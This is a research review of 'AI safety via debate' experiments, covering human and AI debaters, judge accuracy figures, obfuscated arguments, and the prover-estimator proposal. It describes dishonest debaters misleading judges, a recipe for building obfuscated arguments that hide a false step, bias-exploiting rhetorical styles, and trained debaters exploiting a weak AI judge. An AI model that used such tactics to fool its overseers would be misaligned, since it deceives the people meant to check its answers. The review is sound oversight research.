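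Only the debaters could read the story, and general knowledge didn't help the judge because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters therefore knew far more than the judge, unlike in a British Parliamentary debate. But their advantage came only from having read the story, whereas an expert in medicine or physics also has concepts and skills that a lay judge lacks.

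The judge's one kind of firm evidence was exact quotations from the story. A speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations in yellow, so the judge could tell which quotations were genuine. In American school debates, someone has to ask for the source to check a quotation. Debaters could still choose misleading passages or misdescribe what they meant.

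Both debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing the other's, and after that they took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who stops at 99% scores about −0.01 if right and −6.6 if wrong, so bluffing is costly and judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

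Consultancy worked the same way, except that the lone adviser had twice as much space per speech. These were the main results:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

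Michael and colleagues assigned the answers at random, so neither side should have had better debaters on average. The honest side won 84% of the time, which implies that arguing for the truth added about 34 percentage points to an even 50% chance of winning. Even perfect judges would probably have chosen the honest side only about 92.5% of the time, because the official answer to some questions was debatable or wrong.

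The advantage over consultancy is less certain. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and the true gap could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the mix of participants differed. After adjusting for differences between judges, the result was only just statistically significant.

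The judges were only partly lay judges. The same 19 people took turns debating and judging, and most had at least a year's experience of competitive debate. They learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Skill at judging seemed to matter a lot. The best two judges were right in all 36 of their debates, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. People without this training might do considerably worse.

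Debate also helped judges better gauge how much to trust their own verdicts. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are right. A calibration error of 0.11 means confidence and accuracy differed by about 11 percentage points on average. Judges were still overconfident when they felt most certain, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident about a debate.

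Judges in consultancy scored worse on average than the −1 they could have gotten by stopping immediately at 50%. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for part of this, and confident mistakes account for much of the rest. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

### The same question with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on the same question. They picked these examples because they were interesting, so the transcripts show what an opponent can contribute but not how often either method works.

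The story, "The Cool War", is about Pashkov, a Russian spy ordered to kidnap an American colonel and take his place. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The honest debater opened with quotations in which the Cubans, arrested after a cache of weapons was found, blame "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted what Pashkov told the Cubans when they met: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and, on its own, supports the wrong answer well. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose from 50% to 70%, partly because they had overlooked the weapons in the honest debater's quotation. The judge asked the honest debater to show that the fat little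 Russian was Pashkov, and the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation with the Cubans.

In the second round, the honest debater quoted Pashkov giving his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat". The dishonest debater argued that Russia and Cuba were allies against the United States. The judge admitted to having missed the weapons and moved to 60% confidence in the right answer, but still wanted to know how Pashkov had framed the Cubans.

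The honest debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov, who had taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The dishonest debater finally quoted more of the sale, including Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket, which helped the honest side. The judge finished 99% confident in the right answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater hadn't disputed it.

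In the consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer and relied on the same remark about disturbances. The judge questioned the adviser over 11 rounds and asked what evidence someone on the other side would use. The adviser mentioned that the Cubans had been caught with weapons, but left out the planted invoice and the Cubans' complaint about the Russian. An earlier speech had included the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but no opponent was there to explain why it mattered. The judge ended up giving the wrong answer a 60% probability, suspecting that the adviser was hiding something.

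### What caused the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues read all the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each kind, and labelled the causes. A single mistake could have several:

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
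| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest side didn't respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The last row shows the main weakness of consultancy: a lone adviser can leave out anything inconvenient, and the judge has to guess what is missing. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side argued badly. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters would raise judge accuracy, but recognise that dishonest debaters would improve too. Their debaters may have missed deceptive strategies that stronger ones would find.

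Rhetoric and style contributed to only about two wrong verdicts in debates, and superficial behaviour by a debater contributed to about three. That is some evidence that emotional appeal didn't determine the results. But the debates were written, the judge didn't know who the debaters were, and the judge had no stake in the fictional events they argued about. Emotional appeals would be more likely to work in debates about politics or ethics.

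The experiment also offers indirect evidence about accuracy. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters versus 362), yet judges learned less from the consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent can't refute it. Judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers hadn't told them to punish lying. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, by contrast, listeners heard only one side and could hardly tell who was making false claims.

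In a questionnaire after each debate, both debaters rated how accurately each of them had represented the facts of the story, and the judge rated how compelling each side's evidence was. Judges gave human debaters' evidence an average of only 2.5 out of 5. The accuracy ratings could have shown more directly whether accuracy was linked to winning, but the main results don't include them. Even if those ratings favoured the winners, they would be hard to interpret, because everyone had seen the right answer before filling in the questionnaire.

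### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, also used QuALITY stories. They paid experienced writers to argue for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three extracts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the whole story and any other material.

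Judges saw either the story alone, the story with extracts, or the story with extracts and both arguments. They rotated through these conditions but never saw the same question twice. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted hurried readers and had also struck careful ones as the best decoy. Extracts raised judges' accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

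Some judges didn't trust the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 51 said they had used them and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Length also had a small effect. Ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and one more extract added 4.2 points. Arguments for the right answer weren't longer than the others, so this preference didn't help the honest side.

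A natural explanation was that the two writers never replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired writers to rebut each of the original arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The judges were the best 16 of 32 from a trial run, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. These figures were 72.8% and 20.4% with arguments, and 72.2% and 20.7% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant.

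In this experiment, two people graded a sample of the arguments and rated those for correct answers higher on average than those for wrong ones. Judges still did no better with the arguments than without them.

These results conflict less with those of Michael and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who can already look at the story, and their judges were right about 75% of the time without any arguments. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one adviser, using judges who would otherwise have been guessing. Two debaters could well be better than one adviser even if a few minutes with the text is better than either. Judges who can look at the story can also reasonably rely on it instead of trusting two strangers, one of whom is arguing for a falsehood.

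The judge's chance to ask questions probably mattered too. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability after the opening speeches and recovered only after asking for particular evidence. Parrish and colleagues' judges couldn't ask for anything. Their writers also never had to defend an argument over several rounds, whereas Michael and colleagues' debaters knew that the judge could always continue the debate.

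The number of rounds alone is a weaker explanation, because Michael and colleagues' debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not many more than two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which tested AI debaters, found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two.

Finally, Michael and colleagues' judges had more practice at judging arguments and could take as long as they liked, while the online workers typically answered in about a minute. The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so their results can't show how much each difference contributed. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael acknowledged that the positive result came from only one domain.

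### How dishonest debaters won at physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate on questions where judges lacked understanding, not just access to a text. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The problems need little mathematics but easily confuse people. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. *Writeup* explains how debates failed but not how often, so it can't be compared with the 84%.

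At first, debaters took turns writing short, free-form statements. These debates were unreliable even when capable, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour judging. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking the framework seemed to do worse than those who made a positive case.

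The team responded with a stricter structure. Both debaters supported their answers at the same time, with two to four short claims each, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. The debate moved on to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down in the same way. They repeated this until they reached a claim narrow enough for the judge to decide, and whoever won that claim won the debate. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example works the same way.

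Narrowing the dispute made ambiguous words more useful to the dishonest side. Suppose an iceberg contains a large air bubble, and a dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". The water pushed aside by the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill over only if the amount pushed aside by the ice and air together increased, and it doesn't. The debater can use the first meaning of "displacement" when the opponent denies that it increases, and the second when the opponent denies that the water spills over. This trick is difficult to explain in 250 characters to someone who finds displacement confusing.

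The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Its answers either show the honest debater where to attack or, if they are inconsistent, provide a contradiction to show the judge. A person can't be copied, so one version for humans replaced the copy with a teammate who had left the room and had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, though they had not yet tested the version with teammates.

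In *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano list further repairs. To deal with true claims that add up to a misleading case, they let debaters argue about which answer the claims supported together. To stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, they deducted part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. They also screened judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could reason well but didn't know the subject.

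### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules solved the problem Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which almost every step is true. Neither debater knows which step is false, so the honest debater can see that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about a very large number that isn't prime but is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater cites a test proving that the number has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that no such factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to guess which one unless he knew roughly where a factor was. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Bob could always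 tell which half of Alice's count was wrong.

A dishonest debater can build such arguments deliberately. Suppose *F* is false. The debater picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these prove *F*, so one of them must be wrong: the first if *A* is false, the second if *A* is true. Each claim looks 50% likely to be true. The debater can defend each of them in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. The first claim, for example, becomes "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that statement is true, then *A*". There are now four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After *n* rounds of splitting, there are 2ⁿ claims, and still only one is false. With ten rounds, a judge who checks a single claim at random has less than a 0.1%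 chance of finding it.

The factoring example does look suspicious, but judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics answers, and each had around 20 to 30 steps before it was half finished. An error in any one of many steps could have ruined the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side on it. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

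This would weaken the original case for AI debate, because Irving and colleagues' mathematical result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater without that power may know an answer through experience or intuition but be unable to find the error in someone else's reasoning. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could rely on an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

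Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments in their debates. That may be because a few passages can settle most questions about a story, and a debater who has read it can find them. Their experiment is therefore reassuring about questions where debaters can point to evidence, but it provides little evidence about long chains of technical reasoning.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, offers a theoretical reply. One debater, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to identify the false one, and the prover can challenge these estimates. If one of 100 claims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each claim a 99% chance and still reject the conclusion. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is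 can't reliably show that any one estimate is wrong. The proof uses computational indistinguishability, meaning that no debater with limited computing power can tell such estimates from the truth. It also assumes that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer, so it may not cover an honest argument in which every step is essential. Finally, the judge must assess the smallest claims reliably enough to reward the truth, which a mathematical proof can't establish.

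### Who knows what

In the story debates, both sides had read the same text. Opponents in court often know different things, and economists have studied how that affects the search for facts. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, ran a laboratory comparison of adversarial procedure, in which rival parties present the evidence, and inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral official leads the inquiry. Which one uncovered facts better depended on who held what information. This makes sense, since an opponent can hardly expose a hidden fact without some hint that it exists. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, used a mathematical model and also found that neither procedure is always better. The parties know more than a neutral official, but each produces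 the evidence that most favours its own side. Michael and colleagues point out a further difficulty with using inquisitorial procedure for AI. Developers would first have to train a system to seek the truth, which is the problem AI debate is meant to solve.

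## AI debaters before lay judges

In four recent experiments, AI systems argued for opposite answers to questions with known answers, and people judged the debates. Judge accuracy ranged from 88% down to about 51%, which is barely better than chance. The most accurate judges could see which quotations from a hidden text were genuine, while the least accurate had to rely on the debaters' accounts of what happened in a detective story. But the experiments differed in so many other ways that the gap in accuracy can't be attributed to checked quotations alone.

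### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models the reading task that Michael and colleagues had given to human debaters. Both debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and only they could read the science-fiction story. Each wrote three arguments of up to 150 words. Software marked the quotations that matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. A lone consultant could write up to 300 words at a time, so judges read the same amount under either method.

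People judging these debates picked the right answer 88% of the time, against 78% with a consultant. Both figures are slightly higher than with human debaters (84% and 74%). People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording of some questions probably made the right answer easier to guess.

The judges knew nothing about the stories, but they had more practice than most lay judges. The researchers recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who did best at agreeing with the other judges and writing good explanations. They chose not to select judges by accuracy because supervisors of advanced AI would have no answer key. Even so, people selected this way are probably more accurate than average, and 88% may overstate how accurate an untrained judge would be.

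Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters get better at winning. They strengthened a debater by having it write up to 16 versions of an argument and having a second model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The second model couldn't read the story either, so it could select for persuasiveness but couldn't select directly for truth. They entered 20 debaters, built from four language models, in a tournament and gave each an overall Elo rating.

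Each debater also received one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Suppose the first is higher by *g* points. When two copies of that debater face each other, the probability that the judge picks the correct answer should be

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

The gap between the truthful and false sides is another way of expressing the truth advantage. With no gap, the judge is right half the time, and with a gap of 100 points, the judge is right 64% of the time. As debaters became more persuasive, the gap grew and the judge became more accurate. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

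The consultancy result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI messages became less accurate when selected for persuasiveness with no opponent present. The debate result suggests that the same pressure to persuade can help the judge when there is an opponent. If that holds generally, developers could get more accurate verdicts by training debaters to win, which the 2018 proposal requires.

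The tournament result is only indirect evidence about people, because the judge was a language model. Persuasiveness also depended mainly on the debater's underlying language model. A better model is probably better at both finding the decisive passage and arguing, and the rise in accuracy may come more from finding the passage. Picking the best of 16 drafts also puts only mild pressure on debaters to persuade. A system trained on many thousands of debates would have far more chances to discover a judge's weaknesses.

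### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Many people already have opinions on these topics that a debate would have to change, which isn't the case with an unfamiliar story. The researchers recruited judges with mainstream beliefs and judges with sceptical beliefs. The judges consulted either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single adviser.

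Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2 points on COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges who began with the wrong answer also moved towards the right one, but their accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

Mainstream beliefs on these topics usually lead to the right answer, so debate helped most when the judge already favoured that answer. Debate seems to have moved both groups of judges towards the truth while widening the gap between them. This is a mixed result for supervising AI, because nobody will know in advance which of a supervisor's beliefs are wrong.

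Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern on topics where people's opinions are probably weaker. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were online participants told not to look anything up, and they chose a statement before and after the debate. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence their choice.

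Carro and colleagues balanced the judges' prior beliefs by design. They asked each participant a general question, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and aimed for a sample in which half held the right general belief and half the wrong one. Where one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. The results for the two groups were as follows:

| Method and judges' general belief | Number of judges | Right before | Right after |
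|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, right belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In debate, 19 judges moved from the false statement to the true one, and four moved the other way. In consultancy, where an adviser had no opponent, 16 moved to the true statement and 18 moved away from it, so judges did not become more accurate. Yet their confidence rose more after consultancy than after debate.

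The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is less impressive. Only 53 of 92 answers were right, and 92 coin tosses would give 53 or more heads about 9% of the time. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so some of its rise could have come from people abandoning a bad guess.

In two of the project's other experiments, people judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people moving to the true statement and 25 moving away from it. The gain is smaller than the 16 points in the first experiment, but it comes from many more people, and 59% is clearly better than guessing. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because only 80 people judged consultancies and the difference between 59% and 49% could still be due to chance.

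People with the wrong general belief gained 24 points from debate in the first experiment, compared with 9 for those with the right belief. Those with the wrong belief had much more room to improve, and more than half of them still chose the false statement after the debate. Sceptics about COVID-19 or climate change may also have held their beliefs more firmly than people who had never heard that scientists have photographed a black hole. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because they expected people's prior beliefs about them to be weaker.

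Balancing the beliefs also means that 57.6% doesn't estimate the general public's accuracy. If 80% of the public held the right general belief and each group did as well as it did in the study, accuracy would rise from 53% to about 65% after debate. The balanced sample is better for the study's purpose, which was to test whether debate can correct people who start out wrong.

Carro and colleagues may have made the dishonest side's task too hard by requiring each debater to argue consistently with a general position. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States limited an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. To defend it, the dishonest debater had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It argued, "You cannot ban something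 that doesn't functionally exist." The honest debater only had to mention Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. A dishonest debater with a free choice would surely have picked a better argument.

A better argument was available. The US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971, so the "false" statement is partly true. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and that no experts checked them. Mistakes in the answer key would make judges look less accurate than they were.

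### Panels of judges

A developer could ask several people to judge each debate and take a vote. Carro and colleagues simulated this by grouping judges who had separately seen debates on the same question into 72 panels of three. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of panels. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose to 65.3%, the highest in any of their human experiments. The same weighted vote taken before the debates would have been right in 45.8% of panels.

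The two voting rules differed by only two panels out of 72. Most of the rise from 45.8% comes from the debates, not the voting, since individual judges were already right about 59% of the time after a debate. The remaining gain of six or seven points is plausible but uncertain with so few panels. Weighting by confidence makes sense in this experiment because confident judges did better, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

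In one experiment, group discussion did not make judges more accurate. After judging a debate alone, people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, with six people switching to the true statement and seven switching away from it. Average confidence rose by about five points even though accuracy did not improve, as also happened with the lone consultant.

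Carro and colleagues also report that judges in a correct minority sometimes gave way to a mistaken majority, but these were AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed. Correct minorities in seven-judge panels gave way 11.1% of the time, and mistaken minorities 27.8%. The reversal was statistically clear in panels of seven but not in panels of three. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. In the discussions among people, almost equal numbers switched to the right and wrong answers, so there was no comparable tendency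 for the wrong answer to win.

### Rhetorical style

None of these experiments varied how debaters argued while keeping the case the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate but not the full story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the right side.

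In most debates, one side used one of four styles meant to exploit a bias in human judgment: jargon, verbosity, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to cling to what they heard first. The researchers assigned the style to the honest side in half of these debates and to the dishonest side in the other half.

On average, a style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people judged each style, and none of these effects was statistically significant on its own. None of the four styles was an emotional appeal, so the experiment didn't test whether emotional appeals would work better.

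The average hides a difference between the speakers:

| Who used the style | Number of judges | Chose the first speaker | Chose the second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between 66.9% and 49.7%. Compared with debates in which nobody used a style, the second speaker gained 21 points by using one and the first speaker gained nothing, so almost all the evidence that style helps comes from the second speaker. The first speaker may already have been so far ahead that a style could add little, or the small group that saw the plain debates may have happened to favour the first speaker.

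Liu and colleagues also screened the dialogues before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each dialogue, and it was kept only if the style had moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. People therefore saw examples that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or wordiness would probably have less effect. The screened examples may still be the relevant ones for AI debate, because training debaters to win would also filter out whatever doesn't work on the judge.

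A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the style. To change one thing at a time, the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using it. In a real debate, the opponent could have translated the jargon or pointed out the fallacy. The experiment shows how a style affects judges when nobody objects to it, but the 2018 proposal relies on someone objecting.

Judges rarely noticed the styles for themselves. Of those who saw a debate with a style, 55% reported some biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who saw a plain debate. Only 30% correctly named the side that was using a style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the style may have protected them, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a speaker may be readier to call that speaker biased.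 Experience of judging debates did not make people more accurate.

Liu and colleagues don't emphasise their most discouraging result, which is that their judges were right only about 51% of the time, both overall and in the plain debates. The truthful side therefore won only about one percentage point more often than chance, an advantage much smaller than the average effect of a style. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas Khan and colleagues found that their judges' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well.

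One story, about a diamond necklace that disappears at a party, shows how the judges went wrong. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with unusually large coat pockets. Of the 50 judges who explained their verdict in this case, 34 relied on physical evidence, and 29 of those 34 were right, compared with only four of the other 16. Many judges reasoned that the colonel had somewhere to hide the necklace.

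Across all four stories, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help. But nearly all the judges who cited it were judging one of the two easier stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

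### Does it help to speak first?

In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial advantage for the first speaker. They say they balanced the order by having the honest side speak first in two of the four stories and second in the other two.

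That balance doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story, because the order within each story never changed. The honest side happened to speak first in the two stories that judges found easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy by story was as follows:

| Story | Honest side spoke | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% |
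| The diamond necklace | First | 66% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% |

The last two stories had the same speaking order, yet accuracy differed by 22 points, so the story clearly matters. Four stories are too few to show how much of the remaining difference is due to order. The six AI models' verdicts are weak evidence that order played a part. On the plain debates, the models were right more often in the two stories where the honest side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts) than in the other two (5 of 12). The honest case was therefore not obviously weaker where it was presented second, although people and AI models may find different cases hard.

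Other studies don't settle whether it is better to speak first or second. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Barnes and McPartlon's tournament judges marked down the team that opened the debate. The simplest remedy is to run every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, and as Khan and colleagues did with their model judges.

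### Why accuracy ranged from 51% to 88%

The four experiments gave judges very different things to work with:

| Experiment | What only the debaters knew | What judges could check claims against | Debaters' turns | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The whole story | Quotations verified by software | Three each, up to 150 words | 88%; consultancy 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | More detail on a familiar subject | Their own knowledge and beliefs | An exchange with the judge | 70%; consultancy 4–10 points lower |
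| Carro and colleagues | More about an unfamiliar subject | General knowledge, with no verified quotations | Three each, up to 100 words | 58%, up from 41%; consultancy 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole story | Only what the other debater said | Three each | 51%; consultancy not tested |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. The first three experiments fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues' judges had no beliefs about the story and could learn the decisive facts from a few quotations, while the judges in the other two experiments often had to be persuaded to give up a belief.

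It doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' result, because their judges also knew nothing about the stories beforehand. The experiment closely resembles Khan and colleagues': only the debaters can read the story, and each side gets three turns. But it differs in at least four ways that could each have lowered accuracy. Judges couldn't verify what debaters said about the text. The researchers planned the content of each speech and prepared the same number of reasons for each accusation, so the honest side couldn't keep adding its better evidence. They also chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had suspected most, while Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. And most of their judges had done only a short practice round, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges had trained for the task.

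An experiment could separate these explanations by rerunning the detective debates and introducing verified quotations and free choice of evidence one at a time. Until then, the 88% is best read as what selected judges can achieve on clear questions with checkable evidence. The 51% result shows that an opponent alone does not make lay judges accurate.

### AI judges and trained debaters

Developers may prefer AI judges to people because they cost less, but the results are less consistent. In Khan and colleagues' reading task, model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. When nothing is hidden from the judge, debate sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Elasky and Nakasako tested coding and reasoning problems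 and found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, partly because judges accepted plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later let a critic agree or disagree with a stronger model's answer (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). This helped in three of five model pairings, those in which the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues' review, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that such training reduced reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers intended. The review also reports that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker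 AI judge, accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

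## When the findings should carry over to AI debate

Findings about debate judges should carry over best to AI debates in which a person reads written arguments, can check the important claims and decides a question of fact. They are a weaker guide to what AI debaters will do, because training a system to win puts far more pressure on the judge than a tournament does. A mathematical model of debate is a useful starting point because it shows which problems remain even when debaters never lie and the judge weighs evidence correctly.

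### When the most persuasive answer is accurate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) reduces debate to a game called feature debate. The world consists of many separate facts, or features, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features. Each names an answer, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it. After each debater has had *N* turns, the judge works out the expected answer from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

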